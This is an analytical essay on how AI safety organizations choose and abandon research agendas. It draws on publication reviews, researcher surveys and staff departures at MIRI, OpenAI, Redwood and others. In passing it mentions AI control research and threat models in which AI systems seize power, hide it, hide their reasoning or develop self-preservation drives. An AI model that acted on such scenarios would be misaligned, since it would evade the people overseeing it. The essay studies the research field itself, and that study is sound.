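*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviews only company papers, published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorts 80 relevant papers into nine approaches and notes two more that academics and civil society had explored but the companies hadn't published on. It also considers what incentives companies have to pursue each approach, because some safety research may stay private for good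 reasons.

Eighty papers are too few to show how each company's interests changed. Spread evenly over three companies and nine approaches, they come to about three papers per company per approach in two and a half years. If a company's interest in an approach stayed constant and it averaged three papers every two and a half years, it would still publish none in about 5 percent of such periods and six or more in about 8 percent. Sorting the papers by approach adds more uncertainty. When Stein-Perlman (2024) posted a summary of the report, Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, looked through the entries in his area and commented that he assumed all the data were fairly noisy.

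The annual shallow reviews have grown from about 200 links in the first, in 2023, to about 300 in the second and about 800 in the third, which covers the year to November 30, 2025. Growth of 20 percent a year would have raised 200 links only to about 290, so most of the increase probably comes from a more thorough search, which Arb Research gives as one of its two reasons for the rise. For the 2025 edition, Arb Research gathered more than 3,000 links, used language models to filter and sort them provisionally, and then checked them by hand. Even so, a commenter from the company AE Studio pointed out that the titles given for three of the company's papers didn't exist, although the links led to real work.

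None of these maps separates continuing authors from newcomers, so they can't show how much of the field's change came from researchers changing their minds. Kirchner and colleagues and Arb Research have released their data, which would be a starting point for separating the two groups.

### Three agendas over three years

The shallow reviews estimate how many full-time staff work on each agenda, so readers can follow a few agendas from year to year.

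| Agenda | Staff in 2023 | Staff in 2024 | Staff in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI control | About 10 | 9 | 5 to 50 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Sparse autoencoders | No separate estimate | 10 to 50 | 50 to 100 |

AI control, the agenda that Redwood began, spread from one organization to several. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists only Redwood and its researchers under this agenda. A year later, the list also included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, and the number of listed publications had risen from five to 22. The staff estimate for 2025 is too wide to show whether the number of people working on it grew.

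If Redwood had specialized deliberately, we would expect it to consider leaving control research once larger organizations took it up. It hadn't left by late 2025, but its leaders had always expected AI companies to carry out their ideas, so the companies' interest was a sign of success as well as a reason to move on. The publication lists also don't show whether the companies' control researchers had switched from other safety topics or were new to the field.

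The learning-theoretic agenda is Vanessa Kosoy's attempt to develop a mathematical theory of agents, both human and AI, and to use it to define what it means for an AI to be aligned with someone. Its staffing has hardly changed, and all three editions link to a critique by Matolcsi, but its funders have changed. The funders listed in 2023 were MIRI, the training program MATS, and two grantmakers. None of the four was on the 2025 list, which included two British government bodies. Some of the money may still have come from the same donors, because grantmakers often pass on one another's funds, but Kosoy evidently didn't keep the agenda just to satisfy one funder. Three years of stable staffing can't show whether she kept it because she was a committed specialist or because she was too attached to it.

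Paper counts can be misleading, as the record for sparse autoencoders shows. The 2025 edition lists 44 publications on them, more than on almost any other agenda, even though several groups reported disappointing results that year. One of the 44 is the negative study by Kantamneni and colleagues. In a topic count, a paper that gives researchers a reason to leave a topic still counts as more activity on it. The review period also ended the day before Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its broader pivot.

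### How broad the coverage is

The website for *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 74 agendas and matches them to a set of alignment problems. It lists 24 agendas that might help with the problem that human values are hard to specify and easy to get slightly wrong, but only six that might help with corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

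Arb Research also labels most agendas by the difficulty of the situation they are meant for. In the optimistic case, for example, models' written reasoning reflects how they think, and dangerous abilities are harder to develop than alignment. In the worst case, AI systems widely seek power and are good at hiding it. The pessimistic case is in between. The staff figures below are sums of the low end of every available estimate.

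| Target case | Agendas | Staff, adding the low estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 25 | About 1,050 |
| Pessimistic | 19 | About 230 |
| Worst case | 18 | About 230 |
| No label | 12 | Not included |

The agendas seem well spread across the three cases, but roughly 70 percent of the staff, about 1,050 people, work on the optimistic case. About half of them do what the reviewers call iterative alignment, which means training models to give better answers and then correcting whatever still goes wrong. AI companies need this work for their products. Without it, the optimistic case would still have a little over half of the remaining staff. These totals are rough because one person can work on several agendas and some estimates are missing.

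This distribution could still be reasonable. If the optimistic case is much more likely than the others, a field should put more people on it, as Kitcher's model implies. But if alignment is fairly easy in the optimistic case, the last few hundred people working on that case may add very little.

Commercial incentives probably explain the distribution better than a deliberate division of labor does. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) concluded that business incentives increasingly shape AI companies' research priorities. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any major US university it tracked. If researchers outside these companies follow the most cited work, the companies' incentives will influence what they study too.

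### Shared assumptions and shared funders

Many of the 74 agendas share assumptions, so their chances of success are linked. The 25 agendas for the optimistic case all depend to some extent on the assumptions that define it, so evidence that models often hide their real reasoning would count against several of them at once. Many agendas also assume that future AI will resemble today's neural networks. Researchers on one small agenda, which the review calls High-Actuation Spaces, argue that methods such as probes and steering won't transfer if later systems run on a very different kind of computing hardware. If they're right, agendas as different as lie detection and model editing could fail for the same reason.

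Many agendas also share a funder. At least 26 of the 74 list Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as a funder, including eight of the 12 agendas for testing AI systems. According to the 2024 edition, Redwood, Apollo, FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety had together announced about $31 million in funding for 2023 and 2024, and all four listed both Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders. The learning-theoretic agenda had $123,000. Coefficient Giving also paid for the 2025 review.

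One funder's mistaken judgment could damage many research projects at once, though sharing a funder doesn't make them fail for the same technical reason. But a large funder can also see the whole field and fill gaps that individual organizations overlook. In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical safety research across 21 areas, which looks like a deliberate attempt to build a portfolio but doesn't show why any particular grantee keeps its agenda.

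### Why a count can mislead

Reviewers sometimes relabel work that hasn't changed. The 2024 edition lists Jobst Heitzig under mild optimization, the idea that AI should aim for good enough results instead of the best possible ones. The 2025 edition puts his paper on "soft maximization", a closely related idea, under a different agenda. A study that used both editions would record that Heitzig had changed topics. Arb Research warns that its categories are specific to each year, so anyone measuring change should sort the papers from all years into one set of categories, preferably without knowing when each paper appeared.

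It can also be hard to tell whether an agenda has ended. OpenAI's Superalignment team had aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research. In 2024 the reviewers declared only the team's name dead. A commenter objected that OpenAI had dissolved the whole team and that its leaders had left. One of the reviewers replied that related work continued elsewhere in the company.

MIRI's agent foundations research shows that the answer can depend on whether one follows organizations or people. The 2024 edition lists the program as inactive and adds that some of its researchers continue to work on alignment elsewhere. The 2025 edition has a separate entry for agent foundations, which lists Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, both formerly of MIRI, as still working on the topic after MIRI had stopped.

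Incomplete data can look like a change in direction. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, by Kirchner and colleagues, mentions an apparent fall in arXiv papers that they traced to an error in the data. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which counts organizations and staff, has a graph that flattens in its last year, but only because the count stopped in September. Publication delays can also mislead. If papers appear a year after researchers choose a topic, a study that looks for changes within a year of bad news will find almost none, even in a field that responds immediately.

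Small samples are perhaps the hardest problem to fix. In the worked example, continuing authors moved from 40 to 44 percent. With 100 of their papers from each year, the margin of error on that change would be about 14 points. To reduce it to 4 points, a study would need nearly 1,200 papers by continuing authors in each year, more than all the links in the 2025 review. About 50 papers a year would be enough to detect a move from 40 to 60 percent. Publication records can therefore be used to detect a mass departure from a topic but not a modest adjustment, and a single organization rarely publishes enough to detect even a mass departure.

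### Research that nobody publishes

Formal papers are only part of the record. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of respondents considered the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research. Much of the safety work that OpenAI publishes now appears in the long reports that accompany new models, and a simple count would treat each report as one publication.

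Publications also measure effort poorly. The 2025 review lists six publications each for the learning-theoretic agenda, which has three staff, and for safeguards (the filters and monitors that companies add to their models), which have more than 100. A study that relied on these counts would treat the two agendas as equally large. If a company moved 50 people from publishable research to safeguards, someone judging by its publications might conclude that it had cut back on safety.

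MIRI's 2018 policy is a more extreme case. Along with its new research program, MIRI announced that most of its results would stay private unless it specifically decided to release them. It worried that some results might help other people build powerful AI sooner, and it wanted its researchers to explore ideas without first asking whether each would be safe to publish. MIRI continued to publish some work on agent foundations, its older agenda.

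Judging by its research papers from those years, MIRI seems to have kept its old agenda, because they contain almost no evidence that it started a new program and later abandoned it. We know the program failed because MIRI's leaders chose to write about it. An organization with the same policy and less candid leaders could have started and abandoned several agendas without outsiders noticing.

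## Surveys of researchers and staff

Surveys can show whether researchers thought they were doing the right work, which their publication record cannot. The most informative result would be a gap between the work that an organization's staff privately think it should do and the work it actually does. But most published surveys cover the whole field, and the few polls from inside organizations are mostly about how dangerous AI is or when powerful AI will arrive.

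### The gap that would matter

The wording of a survey question greatly affects whether the answer is evidence of inertia. Suppose a researcher at an interpretability organization says that AI control is the most promising approach in the field. A deliberate specialist could say this, since in Kitcher's model some people should work on the approach that looks weaker. She might also say that she wouldn't choose interpretability if she were founding the organization today. That wouldn't show inertia either, because her colleagues have skills that they would partly lose by switching to another approach.

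A survey can test for inertia by asking researchers whether their own organization should work on something else, given what it would lose by switching and what other groups are doing. If most still say yes, and the organization keeps its agenda for years, inertia is the more likely explanation.

Suppose a majority of staff would think this at 40 percent of inert organizations but only 5 percent of deliberate specialists (both figures are invented). If the two explanations started out equally likely, finding such a majority would make inertia 8 times as likely as specialization. Finding no such majority would make specialization only about 1.6 times as likely as inertia, because the staff of an inert organization often believe in its agenda too.

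A gap can also appear at an organization that responds well to evidence. Redwood's leaders gave up on interpretability while some of their staff still preferred it, so a survey at that time might have found a large gap at one of the least inert organizations in the field. A survey should therefore report leaders' answers separately and check whether the gap lasts.

### Whether researchers still believe the threat models

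For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed researchers at safety and governance organizations, including MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, in August 2020. They invited 135 people, and 75 answered. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and to estimate the chance that each of five threat models was the cause.

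In the best-known of the five scenarios, a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world. The other four are a group of AI systems that seek influence, systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five, and 20 percent for all other causes together.

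Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the single-system scenario since their first year in the field. This is evidence that individual researchers revise their threat models, though it relies on their memory of what they used to think. Most of the alternative scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years. Clarke and colleagues point out that respondents may have come to think another kind of catastrophe would happen first, without finding the old scenario any less plausible.

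Respondents were also very unsure, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (a random guess) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). This uncertainty strengthens Krakovna's case for a diverse field.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, who rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers differed sharply from the other experts on some statements and hardly at all on others.

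| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most had taken part in the same fellowship, so their averages may not represent safety researchers in general. The averages also can't show whether these views led people into safety research or developed after they joined. Field found that 63 percent of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. He suggested that unfamiliarity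 causes some of the skepticism, but skeptics may also have less reason to read about the subject.

Field then tested whether arguments change minds. Each participant read one of four texts: an explanation of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a general warning about new technologies, a dramatic scenario set in the near future, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the four changed their opinions by much. This is weak evidence that experts are stubborn, because the readings took a few minutes and offered no new experimental results, and a reasonable person may not change a considered view that quickly.

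Results like these depend heavily on who is surveyed. RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent of AI researchers named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence as their greatest worry. People at safety organizations are a small, unusual part of that population, so a poll of AI researchers in general is weak evidence of whether safety staff believe in their own agendas.

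### Whether they would spread the field's effort differently

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) covers about 125 alignment researchers, 18 percent of whom led or helped lead an organization. Most did not think existing agendas covered the range of plausible approaches well, or that the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived. Yet they were most enthusiastic about testing AI systems and interpretability, which were already popular, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work.

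These answers are compatible, because a researcher can want more variety in the field without finding any particular neglected approach promising. But they suggest that few people would volunteer to fill the gaps. AE Studio suspected that researchers preferred testing and interpretability because progress on them is tangible and prestigious, and Wentworth later argued much the same. AE Studio also acknowledged its interest in the result, since it pursues neglected approaches itself.

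AE Studio also asked respondents to predict what the rest of the community would say. They were good at predicting which research directions others found promising, which someone needs to know to specialize deliberately. They were worse at predicting other beliefs. For example, most didn't expect AGI within five years but thought most of their colleagues did. Someone who chooses an agenda to offset what others believe could therefore be responding to a view that most of them don't hold.

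Two years later, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in the field, surveyed attendees before the event. The results, published in February 2026, cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. They also rated whether the community should put more or fewer resources into particular risks, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

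The mean for AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. The mean for misaligned AI takeover, the danger that many older safety organizations set out to prevent, was −0.14. Respondents who gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned toward more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially toward less. Asked to choose up to three subfields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15 percent of respondents chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14.

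The mean of −0.14 is weak evidence that the field's leaders had lost interest in its original threat model while its organizations carried on as before. With 59 respondents, the mean would have been roughly zero if eight of them had answered one step higher. The question was also about extra resources, and a person who considers misaligned AI the greatest danger can still think that the next dollar should go elsewhere. One respondent explained that their answers mainly reflected what seemed most neglected. Krakovna would want a grantmaker to reason in the same way.

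The published answers also don't identify each respondent's employer. The head of an organization that works on misalignment might want more effort on human takeover but want other organizations to supply it. The survey therefore shows that many leaders would like the field to divide its effort differently, but not that any of them disagree with their own organization's agenda.

One commenter objected that the organizers had partly selected people who already shared a set of ideas, then asked them to read memos in which prominent members of the same circle promoted work on human takeover. The commenter argued that presenting the answers as agreement among leaders amplified views that were already influential, and guessed that the people invited represented about 30 percent of thinking on the subject.

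An organizer accepted that the event selected for certain views but thought the reading had mattered less. The organizers had recommended particular memos only at the start, some of which proved less popular, and soon ranked memos by attendees' votes. The organizer also thought that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though they lacked complete data on this. This is a reasonable defense of the reading list but not of the invitations, because attendees who already shared a view would also vote for memos that supported it. Another critic asked whether the organizers had invited the strongest opponents of the consensus from groups such as MIRI and the Pause AI movement.

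A third survey, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), compared much narrower areas of research. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the researchers invited 515 experts to rate 105 technical areas, and 53 took part. They rated areas out of 5 for importance, meaning that solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and for tractability, meaning that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gave each area a score out of 25.

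Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow came first, with 21.25, but only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. If one of the three importance ratings had been a 3 instead of a 5, its score would have fallen to about 18.4 and it would have come fifth at best. Monitoring AI agents scored 19.70 with nine raters, so its result is probably more dependable.

The method also favors each area's own supporters. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written important papers in the listed areas, and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew. Someone who has spent years on a subject probably thinks it matters, so the scores partly measure specialists' confidence in their specialties. This may be why 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable.

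Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem the Alignment Research Center became known for, was among the areas that respondents rated as important but not tractable at this scale. The question covered only the next two years, so the rating doesn't mean the center should stop working on it.

### What people inside organizations have said

In MIRI's fall 2023 poll on when AGI will arrive, most forecasts were under ten years but one researcher's was 52, so colleagues can share a threat model and still disagree widely. MIRI's staff also disagreed about whether technical research was worth attempting. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence and then leave alignment to the smarter people, while others on the staff had more hope. MIRI planned to expand its research team even though its two best-known thinkers doubted the value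 of some of the work it was funding. It may have been hedging in case they were wrong, or it may have found the work hard to give up.

The same document contains the clearest public example of a staff member disagreeing with a safety organization's choice of agenda. Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, wrote that policy and communications could help in the short term, but research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work to support regulation, such as research on safety standards. She also thought technical arguments for government advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies were needed more than philosophical arguments for the public.

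Thiergart objected to MIRI's pivot, not to an agenda that had lasted too long. She argued that MIRI could perhaps contribute something that nobody else would. MIRI's leaders also appealed to what the field lacked, so both sides argued from specialization but reached different conclusions. Her dissent doesn't show how many others at MIRI had doubts, but MIRI's willingness to publish it suggests that staff there could disagree openly.

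In 2022 Google DeepMind's alignment team produced a survey closer to the kind that would be most useful. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives eight members' anonymous views on 43 arguments by Yudkowsky for expecting disaster. They mostly agreed that a misaligned superintelligence could easily take over and that training a system on a goal doesn't guarantee it will adopt that goal. They mostly disagreed that preventing disaster would require a small group to use a powerful AI in one decisive act, and that a world with any hope of surviving would already have the kind of plan Yudkowsky had in mind.

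The team then listed what these views implied for its work, including better monitoring of models' capabilities, more interpretability research and efforts to help developers cooperate. Krakovna, who ran the poll, wrote about a year later that the team was working on nearly everything on the list. This is some evidence that the team's agenda followed from its beliefs. But she had not repeated the poll, so it can't show whether the same people changed their minds about interpretability before DeepMind's interpretability team changed its agenda.

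Krakovna's team noticed that people often agreed with an argument but disagreed about how much it mattered, and the poll's single rating couldn't express both. Krakovna had hoped other groups would run the same poll. A few people asked for the template, but as far as she knew, nobody used it.

Conjecture polled 23 of its staff in April 2023. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad from a failure to control AI was 70 percent. The median rose to 80 percent when the question also covered deliberate misuse. Conjecture didn't ask what the company should work on, so the poll can't show whether staff priorities differed from the company's agenda.

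Most of the public evidence from the largest AI companies comes from journalists and open letters. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. Reporters look for people with something to say, so the number of sources can't show what share of employees agree. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) described a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. Senior executives signed it too, so it isn't evidence of a gap between staff and management.

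The statement does show how much some employees value anonymity. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) recorded 1,134 names or entries in a copy of the list of signatories made on the day it appeared, 267 of them anonymous. Almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names from a statement that some of their own executives had endorsed. Employees would probably be more cautious about saying that their team's research was a waste of time.

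The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has designed an anonymous survey for employees of six AI companies about their concerns and how their employers handle risk. AIWI promises not to compare or rank the companies, so that employees have no reason to make their own look good. This should make the answers more honest, but it also means the published results won't show whether one company's staff disagree with its agenda more than another's do.

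### Why agreement among staff proves little

Even a survey that found no gap would be hard to interpret. A reader of Conjecture's poll pointed out that Conjecture's founder, Connor Leahy, was already extremely pessimistic and had started the company on the assumption that powerful AI would arrive soon, so people who shared his views were more likely to join. The poll would therefore have found great pessimism whether or not the danger was real. The reader thought similar results from Facebook's AI staff would be much stronger evidence.

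A May 2021 survey of several organizations found the kind of differences this explanation predicts. Respondents estimated the chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The mean estimate was about 80 percent among the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI and about 21 percent among those from OpenAI. Both groups could read the same published research, so different evidence is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

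Staff can also come to agree after they join, because they trust their colleagues or don't want to be alone in disagreeing. People who disagree may also leave. Any of the three processes can produce the same level of agreement. In this invented example, each organization hires 100 researchers and surveys those who are still there two years later.

| Process | Agree when they join | What happens next | Agree after two years |
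|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 90 of 100 | Nobody changes their mind or leaves | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Conformity | 60 of 100 | 30 of the 40 dissenters come to agree | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Departure | 60 of 100 | 33 of the 40 dissenters leave | 60 of 67 (90%) |

A single survey after two years would show no difference between these organizations, but they would respond quite differently to bad news. In the first, almost nobody has ever held another view. In the second, a third of those who now agree were persuaded once and might be persuaded again, unless they agree because of pressure from colleagues. In the third, most of the people who would have argued for a change have left.

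Colleagues can also agree because they know something that others don't. In a survey about the use of AI at work, METR (2026) asked how much AI had increased the value of people's work, and its own staff gave lower estimates than any other subgroup. METR suspected this was because its staff remembered its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The staff may have agreed because they were better informed, although their agreement would look like conformity from outside.

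### A survey that could separate the explanations

A research institute with no stake in any agenda could survey the staff of perhaps 15 safety organizations every six months for three years. To measure sorting, it would survey new employees after they accept a job but before they start, along with people who turned an offer down. To measure conformity, it would follow the same people over time. It would also keep surveying those who leave. Each time, it would ask five questions:

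1. How likely is each of these threat models to lead to a catastrophe?
2. How should the field divide its next $10 million among these agendas?
3. Given its skills, the cost of moving and what others are doing, what should your organization's main work be in two years?
4. What do you think most of your colleagues would answer to question 3?
5. What result in the next year would change your own answer to question 3?

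Question 3 measures the gap between staff opinion and the organization's work. Comparing it with question 2 helps identify specialists, who might want most of the field's money to go elsewhere but still want their own organization to continue. Question 4 would show whether staff misjudge one another's views, as AE Studio's respondents did about timelines. An organization could keep an agenda that most of its researchers have privately given up on, because each thinks the others still believe in it.

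The questions would need precise definitions, because a changed answer is useful only if the respondent read the question the same way both times. CaML, a research group, repeatedly polls a panel of 15 researchers on alignment. One person complained that its questions were too vague, and said their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on what terms such as "post-AGI" meant.

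Comparing answers would be most informative just after important news, such as the 2025 results on sparse autoencoders. The institute could survey staff at the affected organizations and, for comparison, researchers elsewhere who had read the same papers.

| Affected staff after the bad news | Organization a year later | More likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Want their organization to do other work | Has changed its agenda | Responsiveness to evidence |
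| Want their organization to do other work | Has kept its agenda | Institutional inertia |
| Would give the agenda less of the field's money, but want their own organization to continue | Has kept its agenda | Deliberate specialization |
| Rate the agenda as highly as before, while the comparison group rates it lower | Has kept its agenda | Conformity or attachment, unless the staff know something the others don't |

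Answers would be hard to keep anonymous at a small organization, where colleagues might recognize one another's opinions. DeepMind's team published its ratings for each argument in order from agreement to disagreement, so readers couldn't match one person's ratings across arguments. The institute would need to follow people over time, so it should hold the linked answers itself and publish only totals. It could report organizations with fewer than ten respondents as a combined group.

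Large companies could use a stronger method called randomized response. Suppose the question is whether your organization should drop its main agenda. Each person secretly flips a coin, says yes if it lands tails, and answers honestly if it lands heads. Nobody can tell what any particular yes means, but if p is the share of staff who really want to drop the agenda, then

expected share saying yes = ½ + ½ × p

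If 30 of 50 people say yes, the best estimate of p is 20 percent. But the coin flips add noise, so the estimate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for a direct question. The institute would need about six times as many people to match the precision of a direct question, which rules the method out for a nonprofit with 12 researchers.

In a survey of a small organization, nonresponse is a bigger problem than random error. If eight of 12 researchers respond and five of them want to keep the agenda, true support could be anywhere from 42 to 75 percent, depending on what the other four think. The surveys by Field and by O'Brien and colleagues each had a response rate of about 10 percent, which would be about one person at this organization. The survey by Clarke and colleagues had a rate of 56 percent, which would still be too low here.

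Staff would also have a reason to mislead if donors could see their organization's results, because they might lose their jobs for answering honestly. The institute could give each organization its own results privately and publish them under a code name after a year. Funders would then learn how common such gaps are, but not which of their grantees had one.

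## Staff departures

An employee who resigns over a disagreement gives up more than one who reports it in a survey. She can lose her salary, her colleagues and sometimes her shares in the company, so she probably cares about the disagreement. But people leave for many reasons, and only some of those reasons involve the research agenda.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers have more reason to listen to someone who could leave, but she can no longer argue from the inside once she does. Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality often leave first, so the organization loses its best critics.

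An inert organization can therefore become more inert as people leave. Suppose eight of an organization's 20 senior staff want a new agenda, and five of the eight resign. Support for the new agenda then falls from 40 to 20 percent of the senior staff. In the earlier example based on Akerlof and Michaillat's model, a better view dies out if fewer than about 22 percent of senior people hold it, so these five resignations would be enough to eliminate it.

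Staying and speaking up can work well at AI companies because their best researchers are so hard to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with lawmakers in several states. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. These disputes were about politics, though, and it is less clear how often staff persuade a company to change its research.

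### Three questions about a departure

Three questions help to show whether a departure is evidence of inertia:

1. Was the dispute about the research agenda, or about the organization's conduct, such as its honesty or how fast it releases products?
2. Who had changed, the organization or the person who left?
3. What happened to the work afterwards?

If an organization keeps its agenda out of inertia, we should expect some of its researchers to change their minds when the evidence changes, argue unsuccessfully for a new agenda, and leave. If it changes its agenda in response to evidence, the people who leave are more likely to be those who still believe in the old one. From outside, both kinds of departure look like researchers leaving over a difference of opinion.

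The third question matters for the field's portfolio. The field still covers the same possibilities if the organization hires replacements to do the same work, or if the researchers continue it elsewhere, perhaps with less money. The answer can also help with the first question, because someone who does the same research in her next job probably didn't leave her last one over the choice of research.

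### MIRI's agent foundations team

MIRI's agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024 to continue its work independently because MIRI's priorities had changed. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but according to MIRI, they had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of research would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding that MIRI would house legally, but decided to part ways.

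Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had lost much of his research time in the first half of the year to the decision process, and then to applying for grants and jobs. More than a month after losing his job, he still had no funding, so he invited readers to donate monthly.

Demski expected to keep doing much the same research, on when an AI that can modify itself will preserve properties that matter for safety. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him that this would be better than switching. That is a specialist's reason for keeping an agenda, although a researcher who was just attached to his subject would also welcome such advice. MIRI's objection depended partly on how soon it expected powerful AI, so someone who expects it later could agree with MIRI about everything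 else and still continue the research.

The departure is evidence against inertia at MIRI, because its leaders closed a program they had sponsored themselves. Treating every departure as a protest against an inert organization would misclassify this one, and also the departures of staff who left Redwood because they preferred interpretability.

Demski and Sam Eisenstat were still working on agent foundations in 2025, so the agenda survived in the field. The researchers lost a stable employer but gained some freedom. Demski had felt burned out by MIRI's secrecy, which he thought had slowed the research by depriving it of feedback, and he planned to work more openly. A departure can therefore change a researcher's methods even if the agenda stays the same.

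### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

Jan Leike also continued his work elsewhere, but he left OpenAI over resources and priorities. In 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to align superintelligent AI within four years, and pledged 20 percent of its computing power to the team. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later reported that the team received only about 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power.

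Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic and did similar research there, which suggests that he didn't leave because he thought OpenAI was studying the wrong alignment problems.

According to Leike, OpenAI's priorities had changed. But OpenAI never delivered most of what it pledged, so it may not have had those priorities in the first place. Either way, OpenAI can't be accused of inertia, because it closed the team less than a year after announcing it. Work on the team's agenda continued at Anthropic, and related work continued at OpenAI. The move to Anthropic left more of the field's work on this problem at one company, so a mistake by Anthropic's managers could now do more damage.

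Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), left that October. His reasons fall somewhere between disagreement with the company's research agenda and objection to its conduct. In farewell messages quoted in the Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's publication about AI and capitalism, he accepted that a company may reasonably restrict what its researchers publish, but said OpenAI's restrictions had become too much for him. He also wanted to work on issues that affect the whole industry, and thought he could do so more independently at a nonprofit. OpenAI divided his team among other groups and offered to support his new work.

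Like Brundage, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, mentioned publication. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. A company can keep a research agenda but make the results so hard to publish that researchers leave.

### Organizations founded by people who left

Some people who leave start their own organizations. Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The Obsolete Newsletter mentions reports that they had first tried to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, over safety concerns, which Anthropic disputes. Paul Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, also in 2021, and METR later grew out of it. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and then reversed his position, left to start Safe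 Superintelligence.

Hannan and Freeman's theory implies that a field changes mainly through the founding of new organizations, such as those started by departing staff. But a new organization need not broaden the field's research. Suppose an organization has 15 researchers on agenda A and five on agenda B, and the five on B leave to start another organization. If they continue the same work, the field still has 15 researchers on A and five on B.

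| Who leaves | What they work on next | Agendas in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Five of the A researchers | A | Still two |
| All five B researchers | B | Still two, with one at each organization |
| Five of the A researchers | A new agenda, C | Three |

The number of organizations doubles in every case, but only in the third does the field cover something new. The Alignment Research Center is probably closest to the third case, because it developed a theoretical agenda very different from the mainstream work at OpenAI. METR is closer to the second, because its team continued the work it was already doing.

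Anthropic is harder to classify. Like OpenAI, it trains large language models and studies how to make them safe, and Leike could continue his research there, so the two companies' agendas must have overlapped a good deal. Still, the overlap has some value, because when OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, another employer had enough computing power to support similar work.

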